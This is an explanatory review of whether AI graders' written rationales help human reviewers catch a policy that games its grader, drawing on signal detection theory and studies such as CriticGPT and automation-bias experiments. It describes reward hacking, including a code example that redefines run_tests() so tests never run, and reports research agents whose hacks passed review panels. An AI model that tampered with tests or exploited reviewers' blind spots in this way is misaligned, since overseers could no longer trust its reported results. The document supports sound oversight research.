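# Can a grader's written rationale help humans catch a policy that is gaming it?

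## What the grader, the policy and the rationale are, and how detection is measured

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. A program can do the scoring when an answer is easy to check, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests. Essays, medical advice and research reports have no such check, so developers often have a second AI model rate them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The model that rates it may be called a reward model, judge or verifier, and "grader" covers all of these.

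Many graders also give written reasons for their scores, called rationales. A policy can learn to get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. A person who reads the rationale might then notice that something is wrong, but a fluent explanation of why an output earned a 9 might instead persuade them that the score is deserved. Some people expect rationales to help reviewers find flaws, others expect them mainly to raise trust, and others think that only content a reviewer can check is helpful.

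### From a score to a changed policy

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write down what this kind of training tries to maximize. For a grader that scores whole outputs it comes to

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task, y is the policy's output, and r(x, y) is the grader's score for that output. E is the average over many outputs. The policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ, and the reference model π_ref is usually the policy before this stage of training. The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that drift. The formula reflects what the developers wanted from the task only through r.

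One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the policy answer the same task several times and compares the scores within the group. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 10. The method subtracts the mean (5) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (3), which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then makes the fourth answer more probable and the other three less probable. This calculation uses only the scores, so the same scores would produce the same update whether or not the grader wrote a rationale.

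Liu and colleagues distinguish discriminative graders, which output only a number, from generative graders, which write an assessment. A generative grader takes in the task and the policy's output, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and ends its assessment with a verdict from which the training software extracts the score. Generative graders differ in how the score relates to the text. Some systems take the score from the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" after its reasoning. Others sample several written judgments and go with the majority, so a single judgment shows a reviewer just one of the votes. A design called CLoud puts two output layers on the same model, one for the written critique and one for the number.

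Developers regularly use these graders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes a grader that compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs a confidence that the response is better, which the developers convert into the reward. For long research reports, they use a judge that applies a rubric and returns "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "unsatisfied". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and reports that DeepSeek-V4 has a generative grader for tasks that are hard to verify. It adds that developers often document these practices only in part.

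A rubric makes a grader easier to audit, but Liu and colleagues point out that if it leaves out an important requirement, the score can mislead even when the written feedback is fluent. Developers can also train a generative grader only to prefer the right answer, which puts little pressure on it to prefer that answer for good reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to address this by drawing evaluation criteria from human-written critiques and rewarding the grader for the quality of its own critiques as well as for its final preference.

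### Gaming, with an example

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which developers care about but cannot measure directly, from the proxy reward, which the grader supplies. A policy games the grader when training moves it toward outputs that raise the proxy reward but do worse on the true objective.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a training environment with a loophole that makes this concrete. The policy receives programming problems and earns 3.0 points for code that passes the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A function named `run_tests()` carries out the evaluation, and the policy's own code can redefine that function. In its simplest form the trick might look like this:

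```
def run_tests():
    pass   # runs no test, so no test fails
```

The real tests never run, so the solution above these lines gets the same score as a correct program even if it is wrong or missing. The scoring procedure in this environment is a program, but an AI grader that relies on the reported test result would also give this code a high score.

A gamed output scores highly because the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the grading. An honest attempt that contains a mistake does not count as gamed, even if the grader overlooks the mistake. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a policy that has learned that long, confident answers score well will write them even for questions it could have answered properly.

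Wang and colleagues sort gaming by what the policy exploits, from least to most sophisticated. The simplest kind exploits surface features such as length, flattery and formatting. Next come shortcuts in the work itself, such as guessing an answer and inventing a derivation for it. More sophisticated policies exploit the blind spots of a particular judge, and the most sophisticated tamper with tests, logs or tools, as with the overwritten function. More sophisticated exploits are not necessarily harder for a reviewer to catch. A programmer who looks at the code can see a redefined test function in seconds, while an invented derivation may look just like a real one until somebody works through it.

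### Four texts that a reviewer might read

"The grader's rationale" can mean quite different documents. Suppose a reviewer (the human who decides whether to accept the score) sees the program with the overwritten tests alongside one of the following.

- A critique names faults. It might state that line 12 redefines `run_tests()` and that the reported passes therefore mean nothing.
- A justification argues for a score: nine out of ten, because the structure is clear, the variable names are sensible and the run reports no failures. All of that can be true of the gamed program.
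- The grader's full reasoning is everything it wrote on the way to the score, including any suspicion that it raised and then dropped. The one useful remark may sit in the middle of several pages.
- A list of evidence gives line 12, the test log and the sentence of the task that they bear on, and leaves the verdict to the reviewer.

Critique and justification are easy to confuse, since "critique" means any written assessment in many systems. *MuseCritic* (2026), which describes a grader for songs, shows how one system can mix the two. In use, the grader comments on a song before scoring it. For its first training examples, however, another model received each song with the experts' ratings and wrote commentary whose tone had to match each rating. This commentary was justification by design, and a grader that imitates it learns how comments that accompany a particular rating, such as a 4,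 sound. In a second stage, the developers had the grader write new comments on every song and trained its scoring on those comments.

An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between an account of checking and the evidence itself. An AI assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several requirements, including a modest budget. In one condition, its write-up includes a step claiming that it re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed that the restaurant qualifies. This claim is false for the restaurants that exceed the budget, but readers can't tell this from the write-up alone. The evidence is a customer review complaining about an $80 meal for two, with a label linking it to the restaurant.

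A checkable claim is a statement that the reviewer can test against the output, the task or a source. For example, a reviewer can quickly check "line 12 redefines the test function" but can hardly check "the structure is clear". Any of the four texts can contain checkable claims, though a justification need not. A critique may also come from an independent grader, a model that did not supply the training reward and so is not explaining a score it gave. A text is faithful if it names the features that caused the score, which none of the four has to do.

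### What there is to catch

Success for the reviewer could mean at least three things. The smallest is catching one bad output and throwing out its score. A larger success is finding a pattern across outputs, such as a policy that regularly overwrites its tests, which shows that the training run needs to change. Wong and colleagues work at this level, classifying a policy as reward hacking once the responses that use the loophole outnumber the correct ones (or once its answers have largely collapsed). The reviewer might also discover that the grader is faulty, for instance that it gives high marks whenever a log reports success. This doesn't require a gamed output, since a series of rationales on honest programs that all cite the log, and never the code, would be enough to raise the question.

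Skill at one of these does not carry over to the others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, detection depends first on whether the relevant cues are accessible and timely, then on whether the person notices them, and then on how the person interprets them. A reviewer who sees one output at a time has no access to the cue that reveals a pattern. Someone with a thousand rationales and no time to open the programs may spot the grader's habit but miss every individual case. A study that shows reviewers single outputs therefore measures only the smallest of these catches, and applying its result to the larger ones requires further argument.

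### Why trust and detection need separate measures

Researchers can ask reviewers how much they trust the grader or count how often they accept its scores, but neither measure shows whether they accepted the right ones. If rationales make reviewers more likely to accept any score, trust and agreement both rise. The share of correct decisions probably rises too, because most high scores in a healthy training run are deserved. A reviewer who had learned to spot gaming could produce a similar rise in correct decisions. Overreliance, where people accept an AI's wrong verdicts more often than they would without its help, is therefore easy to miss in these overall figures.

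Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to deal with this problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in how ready they are to call an item faulty, although it looks like fading attention. Remedies aimed at that readiness have worked, but they would have failed if the inspectors had become less able to tell faulty items from good ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same approach to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

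The measures need a set of outputs for which the researcher already knows which are gamed. The reviewer flags some and accepts the rest. The hit rate H is the share of gamed outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of honest outputs that the reviewer flags. From these follow two further quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly +1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1.

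Suppose each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. The suspicion levels for honest outputs form one bell curve, and those for gamed outputs form another, centered higher but with a good deal of overlap. The reviewer flags any output that raises suspicion above a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, so it measures how different gamed and honest work look to this reviewer. A value of 0 means that they look the same. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer is slow to flag, so on this convention a higher c means a stronger tendency to accept. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 give d′ = 2.00 and c = −0.50, which describes a person who discriminates well and flags readily.

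### One thousand highly scored outputs

In this invented example, a grader has given high scores to 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are gamed. Without rationales, a reviewer flags 50 of the gamed outputs and 180 of the 900 honest ones. With rationales, the reviewer flags 35 gamed outputs and 99 honest ones. The last row of the table adds a different, hypothetical rationale that points to real faults.

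| Condition | Gamed flagged (of 100) | Honest flagged (of 900) | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 50 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 77.0% |
| Rationale | 35 | 99 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| Fault-finding rationale | 70 | 180 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 79.0% |

For the first row, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.84. For the second, z(0.35) is −0.39 and z(0.11) is −1.23, so d′ is again 0.84. The reviewer therefore tells gamed from honest work equally well in both conditions, and if shown one output of each kind, would correctly pick the gamed one about 72% of the time. Only the reviewer's threshold for calling an output gamed has changed, with c rising from 0.42 to 0.81.

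Accuracy nevertheless rises by 6.6 points. There are nine honest outputs for every gamed one, so accuracy equals 0.1 × H + 0.9 × (1 − F), and a change in the false alarm rate counts nine times as much as an equal change in the hit rate. The reviewer wrongly flags 81 fewer honest outputs and misses 15 more gamed ones, a net gain of 66 correct judgments. A reviewer who flagged nothing would score 90%. The fault-finding rationale helps the reviewer catch 20 more gamed outputs without adding false alarms, but it produces lower accuracy than the rationale that only reassures.

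The reassuring rationale prevented 81 false alarms but led to 15 extra misses, so it did net harm only if missing a gamed output is more than 5.4 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That tradeoff may suit a reviewer who wants to clear a backlog, but it probably doesn't suit someone trying to find out whether a policy is gaming its grader, because rewards that aren't overturned are used to train the policy.

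Real data also show that an interface can shift the criterion while measured accuracy and d′ stay about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the criterion, c, did. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who had no AI. Their c was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when an explanation and uncertainty cues came with it. People who could explore the evidence without seeing any recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. Judging word puzzles is very different from judging gamed outputs, and "yes" here meant "the theme is there", not "the AI is wrong". With about 58 people per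 condition and 20 puzzles each, the study could also have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

In the experiment with restaurant recommendations, Chen and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction from the invented example, with AI models as the judges. As the assistant's account of its own checking grew more elaborate, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the judges became quicker to reject, and false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60%. The judges were no worse at telling good work from bad, since d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and they caught practically every error throughout. However, this was an easy test of detection because the review that exposed each error was always on the screen, and no humans took part.

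These measures have limitations. d′ is independent of the reviewer's readiness to flag only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. It looks doubtful for gaming, because some gamed outputs are crude and others subtle, which would widen their curve. Researchers can test the assumption with graded ratings of suspicion, but not with yes-or-no decisions, because each cut-off on the rating scale gives its own pair of H and F. Small samples also cause problems. If a study contains only ten gamed outputs, a single one changes the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers have to apply a correction first.

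Accuracy is still useful, but an accuracy gain alone cannot show whether rationales help people catch gaming. Accuracy can rise because reviewers notice more or merely because they have stopped objecting. Distinguishing these explanations requires both the hit rate on outputs known to be gamed and the false-alarm rate on honest ones.

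## The case that rationales help reviewers find flaws

The first argument for rationales is that they save reviewers effort. Confirming that line 12 of a program redefines the test function takes seconds, but finding that line unaided could require reading the whole program. If a model does the searching, the reviewer only has to confirm or reject what it finds.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, support this idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For many problems, checking a proposed solution takes much less computation than finding one. Human ratings already rely on this, since people can rate programs that they couldn't have written. On harder tasks, people may be unable to check the output itself but still able to check an objection to it. An output y is then a good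 response to a task x if nobody can produce a valid objection:

good(x, y) ⇔ there is no critique c for which V(x, y, c) = 1

V is the reviewer's judgment of whether the critique c names a real fault, with 1 meaning that it does. The reviewer never has to assess y as a whole. This works only if the reviewer's judgments are mostly right and the search for critiques is thorough enough to find the real faults.

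In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiques make judging easier. They gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees multiple-choice exam questions from five tests. Some participants chose an answer after reading two other people's worked solutions, and others also read two critiques of those solutions. Accuracy was higher with the critiques on all five tests, rising from 82.5% to 90.6% in mathematics and from 58.1% to 60.9% in English reading. Participants were also faster on four of the five. However, people who read critiques draw on more people's work. Compared with a majority vote that used about the same total labor, the advantage shrank to four percentage points in mathematics and almost nothing in English and Chinese reading.

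The same participants then worked with solutions and critiques from two AI models. The solutions helped them a lot, but adding the critiques changed their accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, depending on the model and the test. Each of these results seems to rest on about 64 questions, so a change of three points is only two questions. Human experiments therefore give the premise about effort some support, but less than its intuitive appeal would suggest.

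A second reason for optimism is that models notice things reviewers miss, and the recent evidence for this is better. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some made by the journals' own reviewers and others by AI agents. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised. The scientists judged 82% of those to be correct, and nearly half to be correct, highly significant and well supported.

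Proponents can also argue that a reviewer can do little with a bare score. Someone who doubts a 9 out of 10 has to grade the output again. A rationale contains statements the reviewer can test, and even false ones can be useful. Suppose the rationale for a gamed program praises its sorting routine, but the reviewer opens the file and finds none. The reviewer has learned that this output is bad and that the grader may be awarding high scores without reading the code, which would cast doubt on every other score in the run.

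A false statement in a rationale is stronger evidence of a faulty grader if working graders rarely make one. In the study by Kim and colleagues, between 14% and 18% of each AI reviewer's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer of each paper. If working graders' rationales are about as unreliable as those AI reviews, one false statement is weak evidence that the grader is faulty. Someone checking the rationales would need to find the same error repeatedly, or an error on which the whole score depends.

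### Faults in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. The task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary places him in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the story is set in a video game, as the king's name, "Minecraft Steve", shows.

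The reviewers were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour, from the same pool that had written the critiques the model learned to imitate. For each summary, they listed as many faults as they could find, either unaided or with up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found at least one fault in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% when unaided, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional faults were minor, but the contractors also found more major and critical ones.

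A longer list of faults could just mean that people accept whatever a model suggests. To check this, the study had some contractors write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a subtle fault, and record what the fault was. Other contractors found the planted fault 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. This is the study's most relevant result because the summaries were designed to fool readers.

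The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other faults on the lists were real. They accepted 71% of the faults listed with the help of critiques and 73% of those listed without. The assisted lists were longer, though, with valid faults rising from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The critiques raised the hit rate, but it's unclear how much they improved the contractors' ability to tell flawed summaries from faultless ones, since nobody measured how often the contractors would have rejected a faultless summary.

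Listing faults is also different from deciding whether to accept an output. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task closer to that decision, in which contractors chose the better of two summaries. Human-written critiques made the contractors more accurate, but model-written ones produced only small gains that could have been noise. The researchers then switched to fault-finding, where they expected the effect to be easier to measure. That was reasonable for a proof of concept with 2022 models, but it means the headline result covers only fault-finding, the easier part of a reviewer's job.

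### Recognizing a fault without stating it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer contained a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a human judged how serious the criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information that its critiques leave out.

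On the summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its lead did not shrink as models got larger. On some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the critiques did better, probably because a perfect checker was available to discard invalid ones. The researchers suggest a fairly innocent explanation for part of the gap on summaries. A model might recognize the writing style of a contractor whose work tends to be flawed, and use that to predict that a summary is flawed without identifying a specific flaw.

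A grader's score can reflect a problem that its rationale never mentions, so a reviewer who sees a low score with a weak critique should not conclude that the output is fine. A critique can also catch a problem that a score misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to estimate whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Models writing critiques still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

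### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from summaries to Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4, and they tested it on two kinds of bugs:

- Inserted bugs came from contractors, who edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle errors and recorded what they had done. They also tried to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
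- Natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had already noticed. These were less severe on average and easier to find.

To train CriticGPT, contractors rated several critiques of the same program. They recorded whether each critique mentioned the known bug, invented a problem or raised trivial objections, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT was therefore also a policy with a grader, and in principle it could learn to write critiques that look better than they are. The contractors knew which bug had been inserted, so they could check whether a critique mentioned it, and they agreed with each other more about that than about which critique was better.

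CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons.

The critic also found problems in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much critiques help people judge answers, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Flagging suspect answers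 is also useful, but it is a separate benefit.

CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the contractors, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high". Critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing how strongly the selection favored longer ones, but they did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

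They also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any. The researchers claim that teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result less favorably, writing that CriticGPT could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. Their own experiments favored showing people evidence without the AI's verdict.

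Critiques by human-CriticGPT teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and raters preferred them to a contractor's critique 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The humans helped by filtering out false claims. This fits a review of 106 experiments, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The filtering is worthwhile if false alarms cause serious problems, but a developer who mainly wants to find more flaws could get most of the benefit by running the critic alone.

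Professional developers used AI reviews in much the same way in a smaller experiment. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. With or without a review by GPT-4, the developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4 had identified 42% of them on average, so developers who had its review added little to its findings. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it had commented on. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working unaided. The additional issues they reported were mostly of low severity.

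The researchers instead gave some developers a review that named every planted problem, and presented it as AI output. These developers usually reported all the problems, as the optimistic view predicts, but they took as long as developers who had no help. The researchers attribute this to the time needed to understand each comment and check it against the code. Every comment about a planted problem was true, so the result can't show whether the developers would have rejected false ones.

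### From ordinary flaws to gamed outputs

All of these critics were told to look for faults. A grader that is fooled by a gamed output will normally justify its high score instead. A justification names no flaw for the reviewer to confirm, so the argument about effort doesn't apply. A false statement in the justification could still reveal the grader's mistake, but the reviewer would have to look for it. Experiments on critiques can't show what graders write about gamed outputs, so that would have to be tested separately.

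Developers could respond by requesting a critique of every high-scoring output. Asking the same grader for faults might work if it had detected the problem but given it too little weight, but probably not if the policy had found something the grader doesn't recognize as a problem. An independent grader is more promising, but different AI models tend to detect the same flaws. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans. A second model may therefore miss more of the flaws the first one missed than a second person would.

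Training pressure is a more serious problem for the optimistic case. Reinforcement learning selects outputs that its grader scores highly, including those whose faults the grader misses. ChatGPT's ordinary bugs weren't selected for being hard to criticize, so a critic could be excellent at finding them and still fail on the outputs that reinforcement learning favors. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their encouraging trends would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the answering model and the critic.

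The inserted bugs come closest to testing this, because contractors tried to get them past a critic. Even that mild pressure made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both AI critics and the researchers. McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on hard competition programming problems. They sampled ChatGPT many times to get two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running code, and critiques gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect that this was because far more computation went into finding the solutions than into criticizing them. A training run has a similar imbalance if the policy produces many attempts at each task and the grader writes one short rationale for each.

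To catch gaming, a reviewer also has to find the right fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most studies of AI-assisted oversight check whether people reach the correct verdict, and few check whether they find the actual error. A reviewer who rejects the program with the overwritten tests because its variable names are confusing has made the right decision about that output. But they haven't learned about the exploit, and the policy can keep using it with better variable names.

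Gamed outputs are not always subtle. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that permitted AI research agents to exploit flaws in their evaluations. The agents produced 505 confirmed hacks in 677 attempts, and a review panel that saw only the submitted work cleared 33 of them, or 6.5%. Maximizing their scores did not make the agents good at hiding how they had done it. This is encouraging because it suggests a critique could point to the problem, but the true miss rate may be higher. A hack counted as confirmed only if a panel had recognized the exploit, so the 505 exclude any that nobody recognized. The agents also had permission to cheat, whereas a policy in training may have had thousands of chances to learn which kinds of cheating its grader overlooks.

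## The case that rationales mainly raise trust

Skeptics expect that when a gamed output fools a grader, reviewers who read the grader's praise will find it sensible and approve the score. In signal detection terms, they predict that rationales make reviewers more willing to accept both gamed and legitimate outputs but barely change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the two apart.

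Skeptics sometimes claim that rationales make reviewers miss more gaming, and sometimes only that rationales don't help. A study in which explanations made no difference supports the second claim but counts somewhat against the first.

Skeptics start with how people respond to reasons. Someone who can explain a judgment in detail has usually thought about it, so people sensibly treat detail as a sign of competence. Readers may respond the same way to a language model's detail, which it can produce whether or not it has examined the output properly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite psychological research in which explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanation was wrong. They also mention truth-default theory, which holds that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. A rationale for a gamed program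 may contain nothing suspicious, since a reviewer would also expect to read "The structure is clear and the run reports no failures" about a good program.

Checking also takes time, and a rationale gives a busy reviewer an excuse to skip it. Google DeepMind worried in 2025 that raters may be "spoon-fed" an answer. Even a reviewer who checks may check only the parts the rationale discusses and so overlook problems the grader missed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers did something somewhat similar when they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on.

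Skeptics add that when a grader is usually right, reviewers learn to stop checking its rationales. A reviewer who checks the first fifty rationales in a training run against the programs and finds nothing wrong could reasonably check fewer of the next fifty. But the policy is still changing, and it may learn an exploit only after thousands of updates, when the reviewer may no longer be opening the programs. The grader's good record comes from outputs that didn't contain the exploit, so it is poor evidence about outputs that do.

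### Automation bias

Psychologists described this kind of reliance in aviation long before language models existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of examining the evidence oneself, even when the evidence contradicts the advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that imperfect decision aids lead to errors of omission and commission.

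- An error of omission is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the system did not point it out. A reviewer who never opens the program with the overwritten tests, because the rationale mentions no fault, makes this error.
- An error of commission is following advice that is wrong, despite available evidence against it. A reviewer makes this error by reading line 12, seeing that it replaces the test function, and approving the 9 anyway because the rationale reports that the tests passed.

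Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also reviewed work on complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully when they have several things to do at once, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to give a reviewer a long queue of outputs and tell them to stay alert, though both conclusions rest on the kinds of training and decision aids that researchers had tried by 2010.

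*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This is fairly close to the situation of a reviewer whose grader has just begun to fail. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

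These drops are very large, and the experienced readers presumably knew enough to avoid most of them. But the comparison does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, and part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped the readers. Wrong suggestions were also common, at 30% of the later cases. If gamed outputs were much rarer than that, a reviewer would have fewer chances to learn that the grader can fail.

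Training in how to evaluate AI did not fully protect physicians from a language model's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

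Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed group's average includes three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did about equally well on those, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

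Part of this loss was the missed benefit of correct advice, because the trial compared physicians who received wrong recommendations with those who received right ones and had no group that worked without AI. The trial also did not vary whether the advice came with reasons, and the radiologists in the other experiment saw only a suggested rating. Both experiments show how strongly people can follow a wrong AI, but not whether a rationale makes this better or worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but adds that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

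### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Research on explainable AI, which tries to show users why a model made a prediction, did vary the explanations. Most of this research predates written rationales from language models, but it produced the best-known evidence for the skeptical case.

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than people alone or people working with the AI. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they learn anything from its explanations.

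Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the review tasks, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. On the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument of up to two sentences for each possible answer, and these participants saw the argument for the answer the AI recommended. The AI was wrong on 35% of the LSAT questions, and the argument then supported a wrong answer. Participants earned more for correct answers, and on the review tasks they could not earn the bonus for high accuracy by simply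 following the AI.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But explaining the recommended answer did change people's behavior on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, making them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

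Bansal and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity (d′), but hypothetical acceptance rates that fit their totals for the beer reviews show how overall accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose that people without explanations accept 97% of the AI's correct labels and 50% of its wrong ones, which makes them 89% accurate overall. With explanations, they accept 98% and 57%. Their accuracy is still 89% and d′ is still 1.88, but they now catch only 43% of the AI's errors, down from 50%. Every gamed output that reaches a reviewer with a high score is a grader error, so a similar shift would make reviewers miss more gaming.

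Participants' comments also fit the skeptical account. When the researchers coded a sample of the comments, 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, said they used them to check the AI. On the LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes more work, the figure was only 2%. On the same questions, 63% of participants found the AI's help useful when it included the researchers' arguments in one format, compared with 45% when it showed only confidence, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers had not planned to test these differences in ratings, so they are only suggestive.

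On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended label made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on this task were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they would have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and might have come to rely on it less.

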